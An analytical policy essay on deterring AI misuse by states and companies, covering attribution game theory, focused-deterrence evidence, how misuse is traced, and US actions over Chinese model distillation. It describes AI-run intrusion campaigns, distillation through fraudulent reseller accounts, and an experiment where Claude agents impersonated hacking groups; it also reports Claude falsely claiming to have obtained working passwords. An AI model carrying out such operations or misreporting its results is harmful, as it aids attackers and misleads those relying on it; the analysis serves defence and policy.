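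By Theorem 4, when the defender makes the best possible commitment, no attacker attacks more often than it would without one, and each faces at least as much retaliation after at least one kind of evidence. Commitment helps even though the defender already wants to punish a known culprit, because when it decides case by case, it is too reluctant to retaliate overall.

It does not follow that the defender should punish harder after every attack. In one of the paper's examples, a single attacker gets an opportunity half the time, and the defender sees strong evidence, middling evidence or nothing unusual:

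| Evidence | Probability after an attack | Probability without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nothing unusual | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Punishing after middling evidence deters nothing, because such evidence is equally likely whether or not the attacker has struck. A defender that decides case by case still retaliates half the time after middling evidence, because this attacker strikes so often that half of those cases are real attacks. It also retaliates half the time after strong evidence. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. This raises the attacker's cutoff from one-sixth to one-quarter, just enough to make it give up the less valuable half of its opportunities.

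Proposition 7 generalises the example. If commitment makes the defender more willing to punish after weak evidence, it also makes the defender more willing to punish after comparable but stronger evidence. Baliga and colleagues are therefore wary of a proposal by the cyberwar writers Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every attack launched from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence, and as a tough policy deters more attacks, false alarms make up a larger share of apparent attacks.

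A similar problem arises with mild penalties. Giving the defender a new, milder means of retaliation can increase attacks, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may use it when it would otherwise have used something harsher. The defender may then do better to rule out the milder option in advance. A new means that hurts attackers at least as much as the old one never increases attacks (Proposition 5). The effect of sanctions therefore depends on what they replace. Designating a hacking group deters more than doing nothing, but possibly less than an indictment or a disruptive cyber operation that the government would otherwise have chosen.

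Baliga and colleagues also conclude that when the defender commits to a policy in advance, one attacker's aggression no longer always makes everyone else more aggressive. Suppose that A becomes more aggressive and the defender shifts its suspicion towards A. An attack by B now harms the defender more, because the defender is more likely to retaliate against A by mistake. Preventing B's attacks is therefore more valuable, so a defender that sets its policy in advance will threaten B more firmly than its suspicions alone would justify.

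### Deterrable rather than aggressive

The same calculation indicates whom to single out. When the defender can commit itself, an extra term enters its decision about punishing attacker i after signal s:

extra weight on punishing i = f(i) × (P(s | i) − P(s | 0)) × L(i)

The factor f(i) measures how many of i's opportunities are worth almost exactly i's cutoff, and so how many attacks i would give up if its risk rose slightly. The difference in brackets is how much more likely an attack by i makes the evidence. L(i) is the defender's net loss from an attack by i, including the effects of any retaliation, correct or mistaken. The term does not include an attacker's overall aggressiveness. A state that would attack under almost any threat has a low f(i), however many attacks it carries out.

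Baliga and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on the most deterrable adversaries. In *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a slide presentation on the same research, Bueno de Mesquita describes these as adversaries that are detectable and respond to incentives. A country is more likely to be detectable if it has limited technology and nobody else tries to imitate it. It is more likely to respond to incentives if its own computer systems are vulnerable or its domestic politics make retaliation painful.

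The worked example illustrates this when A's gains are doubled. A then attacks at a rate of 63 per cent and B at 40 per cent, an average of 51. If the defender adds the same pressure as before to A, the more aggressive actor, the rates fall to 55 and 38 per cent, an average of 46. If it adds the pressure to B instead, they fall to 58 and 17 per cent, an average of 38. A's gains cover twice as wide a range as B's, so a slight increase in risk removes twice as many of B's opportunities as of A's. Pressing B also lowers A's rate by five points, compared with eight when the defender presses A directly, because B no longer provides as much cover.

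These averages count every attack equally. If one attack by A did as much damage as five by B, pressing A would be the better choice, and L(i) can account for such differences. The recommendation concerns where an additional threat does the most good, which could still be against a major power. China depends on foreign markets and might respond strongly to sanctions. But because of its reputation, others are tempted to make their attacks look Chinese. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, an operation based in China that had infiltrated government and commercial networks around the world. They named the Chinese state as a leading suspect but warned that another country might have been operating from Chinese territory to mislead investigators.

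For AI misuse, this suggests ranking possible targets by how much they have to lose, which news coverage usually doesn't do. A company that sells to American customers and depends on American chips has more to lose than a hacking unit in a country already under heavy sanctions, so it may be the better target even if the hacking unit does more harm overall. The measures against Chinese AI developers provide some evidence on whether such companies respond.

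### When punishment is scarce

The 2020 model leaves out governments' limited supply of investigators and diplomatic capital. A line of research on crime comes close to concluding that such limits strengthen the case for singling out a few actors.

Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, look for ways to deter offences with as little punishment as possible, because punishment is scarce and costly. As in the crime-wave models in the previous section, crime can settle at either a high or a low level. If offenders are sufficiently deterrable, a greater risk of punishment can move crime from the high level to the low one, after which the authorities punish fewer people than before. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Computational Legal Studies, this shift requires less punishment when sanctions are concentrated than under random or "equal opportunity" enforcement,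 especially if warnings come first.

Suppose ten groups could misuse an AI model, and each would gain 0.3 from doing so but lose 1 if punished. The government always identifies offenders but can punish only two a month. If all ten misuse the model and the government picks two at random, each runs a 20 per cent risk of punishment, which is too low to deter anyone. If only five did so, each would run a 40 per cent risk and all five would stop. Both widespread misuse and general compliance can therefore sustain themselves.

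Now suppose the government publicly ranks the groups and announces that it will punish the two highest-ranked groups that continue to offend. The top two would certainly be punished if they continued, so they stop. Both punishments are then available for the third and fourth groups, which stop for the same reason. This continues down the list until all ten have stopped, with the government singling out two groups at a time and punishing none.

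Random enforcement could achieve the same result with more resources. If the government could punish four groups for a single month, each would face a 40 per cent risk of punishment and all would stop. Two punishments a month would then be enough to keep them from starting again. Kleiman, explaining the research to general readers in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), listed among its findings that a temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have a lasting effect. He compared the two possible outcomes to a school class in which the same children, with the same teacher, may behave well or badly because of accidents at the start of the lesson.

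The number of offenders depends on the order of the list. Suppose that two of the ten groups would gain 1.5 from misuse, more than they would lose from any punishment. If the government puts them first, as the worst offenders, they carry on and use up both punishments every month, so the other eight can misuse the model without risk and all ten offend. If it puts them last, the other eight comply and the government can still punish the two that do not.

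Two theories that seem to conflict give much the same advice about which actors to single out. Both favor pressing an actor that can be deterred over pressing the most prominent offender, if that offender will not respond. When it is unclear who is responsible, pressing a deterrable actor keeps others from hiding behind it, and when enforcement capacity is limited, it frees resources to deal with them.

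The priority list works only if the groups further down understand that they will be next. In the terms used earlier, it is an all-actor policy with concentrated enforcement, not a target-by-target policy that starts with two names. It also requires accurate attribution. If investigators identified the wrong group one time in five, some of the scarce punishments would fall on groups that had complied, and groups would have less reason to comply.

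*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) applies similar reasoning to cigarette smuggling. In its models, targeted enforcement is more efficient than unfocused enforcement. When other policies make smuggling more rewarding, enforcement also has more effect before the illegal market has grown. The same logic would favour dealing with a new form of AI misuse while few groups practise it. But these are simple models, and the paper discusses complications the models omit, including people who do not weigh risks as economic theory assumes.

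### What happened when police singled out gangs

Police in many American cities have tried something close to this, called focused deterrence. They choose a few gangs, drug dealers or repeat offenders and tell them, often in person, which behaviour will bring an exceptional response. Social workers and community leaders usually take part and offer help with jobs, housing or addiction. If a gang member then shoots someone, the authorities use every legal means they have against the whole gang.

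*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, 23 from the United States and one from Glasgow. Twelve programmes targeted gangs and similar groups, nine targeted street drug markets and three targeted high-risk individuals. Nineteen evaluations, including all twelve of the gang programmes, reported at least one noteworthy reduction in crime.

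None of the 24 studies was a randomised trial. In most of them, researchers compared the targeted gangs, neighbourhoods or cities with others that had no programme, and effects tended to be smaller in the more careful comparisons. In Boston in the 1990s, youth homicides fell by 63 per cent, a pattern distinct from the trend in other cities. When Boston revived the programme a decade later, researchers matched the targeted gangs with similar untargeted ones and found a 31 per cent reduction in shootings.

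A newer review, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026), has stronger evidence from 50 controlled evaluations, nine of them randomised trials. Crime fell by 23 per cent relative to the control groups across all the evaluations and by 16 per cent in the randomised trials. Programmes against gun violence by gangs and other groups had the largest effects. The randomised result makes it hard to attribute the whole reduction to other changes in the targeted places, and 16 per cent is the safer estimate.

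This evidence concerns the people whom the police singled out. Fewer studies checked whether others became more active. Only five of the 24 evaluations in the 2019 review by Braga and colleagues did so:

| Programme | Effect on the target | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, second programme | Shootings involving targeted gangs down 31% | Shootings involving allied or rival gangs down 24% |
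| Los Angeles | Violent crime down relative to matched blocks | Crime down in surrounding blocks and among allied or rival gangs |
| Nashville | Drug possession offences down 55%, no significant change in violent crime | Crime down in adjoining areas |
| High Point, North Carolina | Violent crime down 14% | Violent crime up in adjoining areas, but not significantly |
| Newark | No significant change in gunshot injuries | Inconclusive |

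None of the five studies found significant displacement (crime moving elsewhere), and in three the benefits seem to have spread. This counts against a general rule that singling out a few offenders encourages the rest. But five studies are not many, and most looked at neighbouring streets, where crime might rise because the same offenders had moved. Only the Boston and Los Angeles studies examined other gangs, which are the nearest equivalent to B.

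Even the Boston study could not have detected the effect that Baliga and colleagues predict for diverted pressure, because its comparison group consisted of gangs that had no alliance or rivalry with the targeted ones. If those gangs had started shooting more because the police were busy elsewhere, the targeted gangs would have looked better by comparison, and the programme would have seemed more effective than it was.

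Evaluations that compare one whole city with others avoid this problem, because a city's total includes violence by any gangs that the programme encouraged. In New Orleans, total homicides fell by 17 per cent, homicides involving gang members fell by 32 per cent, and other homicides did not change significantly. A large surge among people outside the programme is therefore unlikely. But it is hard to isolate a programme's effect by comparing cities, because so many other things affect youth violence. For that reason, a committee of the US National Research Council could not say exactly how much of the decline in Boston the city's first programme had caused, though it found the evidence compelling.

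### From gangs to states

The spillover between gangs fits Proposition 3, since pressure on some gangs coincided with less violence by others, but it does not confirm the mechanism. Gangs shoot at one another, so when a targeted gang stops shooting, its rivals have fewer attacks to avenge. Braga and colleagues also describe how members may hold back once they realise that their enemies face the same rules. Little of this applies to hackers in Iran and North Korea who use AI to break into American companies, because neither group is responding to attacks by the other.

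Police also have more power over gang members than governments have over foreign suspects. The chronic offenders in these programmes are highly vulnerable to prosecution because they live within the jurisdiction and many have earlier offences that the authorities can use as leverage. A state intelligence service can protect its hackers from arrest, and a state under sanctions may have little left to lose. Foreign governments can put more pressure on companies with customers and bank accounts abroad, so the policing evidence probably applies better to them than to intelligence agencies.

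Another difference is that the messages in these programmes often reached well beyond the first gang the police acted against. They could cover all the young people involved in gangs in a city, and one programme in Chicago addressed 149 gang factions. Each group learned which act would bring a response, saw what happened to groups that ignored the warning, and could expect the same treatment. An Iranian group learns much less from a designation that gives reasons specific to one Chinese company. A closer equivalent would be to announce that any group using a frontier model to attack hospitals will lose access to certain banks and suppliers, and then to act against the next group that does so, whatever its nationality.

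Governments would also have to carry out their threats, and even city police found this difficult. In Rochester, New York, poor communication between agencies led to few enforcement actions, and the deterrent message did not reach its audience properly. The programme produced no significant fall in total homicides or gun violence. An interagency sanctions process that stalls for diplomatic reasons could fail in a similar way.

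The offer of help is harder to transfer to sanctions. The gang programmes gave their targets something to gain by stopping, and the evaluations cannot separate the effect of that offer from the effect of the threat. A state might offer a designated company a clear way off the list, such as agreeing to an audit of how it obtains its training data. Without such an offer, the evidence on focused deterrence is of little use in judging what a sanction can achieve.

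How much onlookers should know is a harder question. *The dynamics of deterrence* favours warnings, but *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* gives a reason for caution. In its model, challengers decide whether to take a resource and owners decide whether to fight back. Deterrence can often develop when challengers learn only what an owner did last time, but it breaks down when they can learn the owner's exact strategy, including how often it gives in. Each owner knows who has challenged it, so uncertainty about the culprit does not explain this result.

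The two findings are compatible because a government can warn others by punishing one actor without revealing how it chooses whom to punish. A developer outside China that sees the United States punish one Chinese company might expect similar treatment. The same punishment would reassure that developer if it also learned that the United States considers only Chinese companies, or shelves most cases for diplomatic reasons.

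## How well misuse can be traced to an actor

One actor's attacks give cover to another only if investigators sometimes confuse the two. To avoid this in cases of AI misuse, investigators have to find out whether the attacker used AI, who operated it, and whether a state backed the operator. The evidence for each comes from different sources, so investigators may be sure of one while knowing little about the others. For example, Canada believed that the intruders in its networks were using AI but named no suspect.

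### From an account to a government

The company that runs a model can usually best tell whether an attacker used it. The company can see each account's prompts, the model's replies, the time of every request and usually some payment details. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic concluded that Claude was doing most of the work partly because it carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. The attackers relied mostly on publicly available security tools, so apart from the speed, little in the victims' records would have revealed that an AI was at work.

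Identifying the operator is harder, because the person using an account may not be its owner. Criminals steal access keys from paying customers, so their activity appears to come from those customers. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties using only stolen keys, and blended the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Resellers cause a similar problem. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. One customer, who probably had links to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a person being tracked. Anthropic could read the request, but it came through an account that was not the customer's.

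Operators sometimes reveal who they are. Anthropic traced a group it calls GTG-10007 to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two members as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. These details do not establish whether the group worked for the state. It probed foreign government networks and collected military publications of the kind that interest state intelligence services, but all of its hands-on intrusions targeted victims in China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor.

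In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not establish who was paying for them. Some of the content seemed to suit clients with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. A government that wanted to respond would know the contractor but not the client. The legal test for holding a state responsible for what private parties do requires evidence about the relationship between the state and those parties.

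Developers can sometimes fill such gaps with outside evidence. Anthropic linked an account in the Central African Republic to a Russian influence organisation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that also independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic could see someone preparing pro-Russian scripts for a radio station, and the project had traced the station's creation and funding to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

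If an attacker runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer sees the prompts. Investigators can still examine the victim's network, trace the attacker's servers and follow the stolen data, as they would after any other intrusion, but they can't get a record of the operator's instructions from a developer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that open models are not far behind commercial ones and that the United States cannot control what foreign developers release. An attacker can therefore avoid a developer's scrutiny and would probably lose only a modest amount of capability.

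### The evidence against GTG-1002

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign. In one example from its detailed report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. These details come from the company's own records and are good evidence that the attackers used AI extensively.

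Anthropic's report states as a finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but gives little explanation of why Anthropic believes this. It does not discuss the operators' language, working hours or payments, or any links to known groups. It includes no server addresses or malware samples and names none of the roughly 30 targets. The victims Anthropic warned could check their own records, and the authorities may have seen more, but outside researchers had little evidence they could test.

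The report calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, and compares its scale to that of state campaigns. If this contributed to the attribution, it is now weaker evidence, because Anthropic itself concluded in September 2026 that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, also questions whether technical sophistication is a good guide to how dangerous an actor is. The operators apparently handed over access to other teams, as an intelligence service might, but criminals also sell access to networks they have broken into.

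None of this shows that the attribution was wrong. Anthropic may have withheld good evidence to protect its methods. But an allied government asked to join sanctions would need to see that evidence or take the company's word. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people understand such cases, and it argued in its report that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence.

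Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more evidence to check. It lists the internet addresses that several groups used. For GTG-20006, which it linked to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, it names the malware and gives one operator's alias. Microsoft had already published its own account of the group's technique of taking control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the new report contained more claims that "cannot be verified". That criticism fits the GTG-1002 attribution better than this one. Still, Anthropic says only that the operator's methods and targets are "consistent with" Russian state espionage.

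### Who appears in developers' reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web, and also covers influence operations from Turkey, South Asia, Africa and elsewhere. An operation appears only if the operator used Claude, Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic thought the case worth publishing, so the report does not rank the worst offenders. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

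*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's finding that at least five malware families use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. Google linked these to several groups, including APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Investigators may find such malware on a victim's computer even if they have no access to the model's records. But an attacker who uses AI only to plan an operation or sort stolen files may leave no such evidence.

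These gaps matter because a government decides whom to suspect partly by how often it thinks each actor attacks. Suppose A and B each carry out 100 AI-assisted operations. A uses a commercial model for 80 of them and B for only 20, because B mostly runs open-weight models privately. If the commercial model's developer catches half of the operations on its service, its reports will show 40 by A and 10 by B.

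A government that accepted these numbers would think A four times as active as B. It would consider evidence against B only 50 per cent reliable, as in the earlier example where A carried out 400 attacks, and might let B go unpunished. But here the two are equally active, so the evidence is 80 per cent reliable. Uneven coverage of actors in public reports can therefore be enough to produce the effect that Baliga and colleagues describe.

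### Whether AI makes attackers look alike

Investigators often identify a hacking group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order in which it uses them. AI could make this evidence less useful. Attackers could have an AI agent copy another group's habits, or different groups could start to look alike because they use the same model.

Balassone and colleagues tested how well AI agents can imitate known hacking groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the public profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. The profiles came from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups that use them. The agents then attacked two simulated networks, each defended by another AI agent that had 30 minutes to prepare. Each of the 20 experiments lasted about six hours. All ten attacks on the simulated company network succeeded to some extent,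 compromising between two and twelve machines. All ten attacks on the simulated military network failed or ended in stalemate.

In the ten successful attacks, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue that this is close enough for investigators to mistake the agents for the real groups. But the researchers wrote the agents' instructions from the same profiles they used for scoring, so the result partly measures how well the agents followed instructions. Each profile also contained at least 30 to 50 relevant techniques, and many attackers use the same basic ones, so an agent imitating a Russian group might match a North Korean group's profile almost as well. The percentage alone cannot show whether an experienced investigator would pick the wrong group.

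The study has other limits. It used only one attacking model, and several of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the software that ran the agents. Real investigators also look at servers, payments and motives, which are harder to copy from a public profile.

The agents also behaved in ways that no profile described. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, they took over the same piece of security software and used it to control other machines. If a model has its own patterns of behaviour, investigators may more easily recognise that an attacker used AI, but find it harder to tell which group was using it.

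AI could also improve attribution. When an attacker uses a commercial model, the company that runs it can read the attacker's instructions. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude also kept detailed notes on the stolen passwords and the progress of each intrusion. Influence operations can be visible even earlier, before anything is published, because their operators may use a model to choose targets and write posts. Investigators can use AI too, and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from the GTG-1002 investigation.

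*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that defenders could also capture an attacking AI agent and examine it to learn what it was trying to do, though this would be less useful if the attacker could update the agent remotely. The paper also warns that states could place agents around the world with few features connecting them to their creators, or hijack someone else's agents. AI can also make investigators too confident. Balassone and colleagues cite research finding that language models give inconsistent and overconfident answers about who carried out an attack, especially when there is little data.

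It is too early to say which side will benefit more, and the answer may differ between commercial and privately run models. But the earlier worked example suggests that the argument about encouragement does not depend on attribution becoming very inaccurate. That example assumed 80 per cent accuracy, and the table repeats the calculation for other levels.

| How often evidence points to the right attacker | B's attack rate before | B's attack rate after A's gains double |
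|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 2% | 7% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% |
| 80% | 32% | 40% |
| 60% | 48% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |

B's attack rate rises most when the evidence is fairly good. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, it more than triples. B rarely attacks at that accuracy, so the few attacks by A that look like B's make up a noticeable share of the evidence against B. When the evidence is no better than a coin toss, B already attacks half the time, and A's behaviour makes less difference. Poor attribution mostly raises the overall level of attacks, but even small errors can let one actor's attacks encourage another's. The exact figures depend on how the attackers' gains are distributed, but investigators of AI misuse are clearly far from the perfect attribution that would remove the effect.

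### Who gets imitated

To study whom a false-flag attacker would imitate, Baliga and colleagues extend their model so that one attacker can try to make its attacks look like someone else's. In the extended model, all else being equal, this attacker more often imitates actors that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy (Proposition 6).

It makes sense for an attacker to imitate an aggressive actor because investigators already expect that actor to attack. It also makes sense to imitate an actor whose attacks nearly always leave a recognisable trace, because investigators who find that trace will be confident that they have the right culprit and less likely to suspect an imitator.

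The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics fits this pattern. North Korea was already a leading suspect for any disruptive cyberattack because of earlier attacks such as the one on Sony Pictures, which made its internet addresses a good disguise for Russian military intelligence. US authorities still blamed Russia, so even a well-chosen disguise can fail. An attacker can also invent a culprit. When Russian agencies broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers in 2016, they hid behind "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. Proposition 6 does not cover invented culprits, because it only considers attackers who imitate other real attackers.

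Imitation also gives guilty states an excuse. A Chinese group can claim that someone framed it, and a government may then hesitate to act on correct evidence.

Proposition 6 suggests that publicly naming an actor that misuses AI also helps others impersonate it. A detailed report on a group's methods helps defenders recognise the group, but it also gives imitators instructions, as the profiles in *Synthetic APTs* did, so a group becomes more useful as a disguise the more thoroughly investigators document it. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing enough for victims to find an intrusion while sharing some identifying details only with other investigators.

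Imitating another group is probably harder on a commercial AI service than on a victim's network. The imitator would have to fake the account's history, language and working hours as well as the attack, and the developer might notice prompts asking the model to copy another group. An imitator who ran an open-weight model privately could avoid these difficulties.

### When better evidence helps and when it backfires

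Baliga and colleagues show that not every improvement in attribution deters attackers. Their Theorem 2 provides a test that first holds everyone's attack rate fixed. If the new evidence then makes attacking riskier for some actors and less risky for none, nobody will attack more once everyone has adjusted.

Theorem 3 describes one kind of change that passes this test. Suppose some of A's attacks used to leave evidence that did not lead to punishment for A, and now leave evidence that never leads to punishment for anyone else. A then faces more risk. Because A's attacks now produce the old evidence less often, that evidence becomes a more reliable sign that another actor attacked, so the other actors face at least as much risk as before.

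Several practical improvements have this effect:

- Investigators detect attacks that they used to miss, and the new evidence never leads them to punish the wrong actor.
- They have fewer false alarms. For example, the Democratic National Committee could make its security tests easier to distinguish from real attacks.
- They detect a larger share of all attacks, while remaining just as good at telling the attackers apart.

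The theorem also implies that if investigators are never confident enough to punish the real culprit, detecting an attack does not strengthen deterrence and may weaken it, because it only adds to the doubt about other suspects. The model does not consider that victims need to know about such attacks to repair the damage.

An example from the paper shows how better detection can backfire. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest leave evidence that points to Israel. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to leave evidence that only a Saudi attack can produce. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2. When the evidence points to Israel, Israel is the attacker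 about 76 per cent of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. The consequences follow in steps:

1. At the old attack rates, evidence against Saudi Arabia would now be right only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against it.
2. Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity.
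3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so evidence against Israel falls to 62 per cent accuracy, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.
4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Both attack rates have risen to 1, although Iran now misses fewer attacks than before.

Something similar could happen with developers' records. Suppose a developer starts detecting previously unnoticed attacks by A's hackers, who use accounts belonging to a reseller in B's country. If the developer reports only that the attacks came through those accounts, governments may become less certain about the attacks B really carries out. The new records would help deterrence if the developer could also identify the reseller's customers. Finding out who is behind an account before passing a suspicion to governments is therefore valuable, although the developer should warn victims without waiting.

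In another example, North Korea is the only possible attacker and the United States is the defender. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least half sure that an attack took place. At first, its only evidence is suspicious activity from North Korean servers, which appears after 3/4 of attacks and 1/4 of the time when there has been no attack. North Korea attacks 1/4 of the time, and the United States retaliates 2/3 of the time when it sees this activity.

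US investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it after 1/4 of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the code. When they see only the suspicious server activity, they have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, because a real attack might have contained the code. The United States therefore retaliates less often in those cases, only 1/3 of the time, and North Korea's attack rate rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Baliga and colleagues conclude that seeking too much certainty is usually a mistake.

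Developers' records could have the same effect as the code. A government that gets used to seeing an attacker's prompts may hesitate when a developer has none to show. It might reason that a group known to use Claude would have left records at Anthropic, but the group may have switched to an open-weight model to avoid leaving any. The risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from missing evidence is greater here than in the North Korean example. Investigators find the code by chance, but an attacker can choose whether to use a service that keeps records.

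A government could reduce this risk by deciding in advance that it will sometimes act without such records. In the North Korean example, attacking would be unprofitable if the government firmly committed to retaliate every time it found the code, and slightly more than 1/3 of the time when it found only suspicious server activity. But North Korea would then stop attacking, so any remaining suspicious activity would be a false alarm and any retaliation would be a mistake.

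## What the United States has done to named Chinese AI companies

The US response to Chinese AI developers is the best-documented case of a government responding to named developers. Since February 2026, American companies have accused several Chinese developers of copying their models, and US officials have warned, threatened and sometimes penalised Chinese firms. The accused companies have domestic rivals that could copy the same models, so the case might show whether pressure on a few companies encourages the others to copy. There is less evidence than the number of announcements suggests, because the US has imposed its penalties for reasons other than copying.

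### Copying through a reseller's accounts

To distil a model, a developer needs a very large number of its answers. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers therefore use resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts, some directly with Anthropic and others through cloud platforms. The reseller spreads a developer's requests across many accounts and mixes them with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

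The developer then sends huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a particular skill, such as writing code, and trains its own model on the replies. Each prompt can look harmless, so Anthropic searches for repetition and coordination across accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a completed answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so that it could use the grades to train its own model.

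Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence linking the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

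The three campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic expressed high confidence in each attribution and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services. Details that identify individual employees are strong evidence if genuine, and much stronger than anything Anthropic published about who was behind GTG-1002. But the post includes none of the underlying data, so outsiders again have to trust Anthropic.

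Earlier that month, OpenAI had sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences, as Taipei Times (2026) reported.

In June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). The same month, OpenAI suspended customers affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused several developers, including Zhipu and, again, Moonshot.

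None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Moonshot later told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. This explanation for K3's improvement could be true even if some Moonshot staff had collected Claude's answers.

### Theft or ordinary practice

Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article, which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, adds that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. Anthropic accepts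 that the technique is legitimate in itself, since AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The disagreement is therefore about permission, and the accusations conflate several wrongs. Using fraudulent accounts is the easiest to condemn, because it is deceptive whatever the customer does with the answers. Training a rival model on the answers may break a contract. Whether it is also theft depends on the harder question of whether a developer owns its model's output.

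The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export law allowed this. Google permits such use but forbids distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A subsidiary that did this with Google's services would have broken Google's terms even if it had used no false accounts.

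The distinction affects deterrence as well as blame. US officials have differed on which conduct warrants a penalty, and a developer that cannot tell what will be penalized has less reason to give up any particular conduct.

### Warnings and threats

On 15 April Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to its official title, the bill aims to prevent foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. As introduced, it defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the copier evades access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training, so a breach of contract would be enough.

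The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers who serve them, and would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their US property.

The bill covers any foreign company that attempts such an attack on an American model, not just Chinese ones, so a French or Korean developer could also be put on the list. In the April text, the Entity List vote also concerns attacks after the first assessment, which would give companies a warning and a chance to stop. Kleiman and Kilmer favoured a similar approach to crime.

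The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the model-theft bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Huizenga also offered the bill's text for the annual defence authorisation bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment for the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not mention the model-theft bill among them, so its prospects this year looked uncertain.

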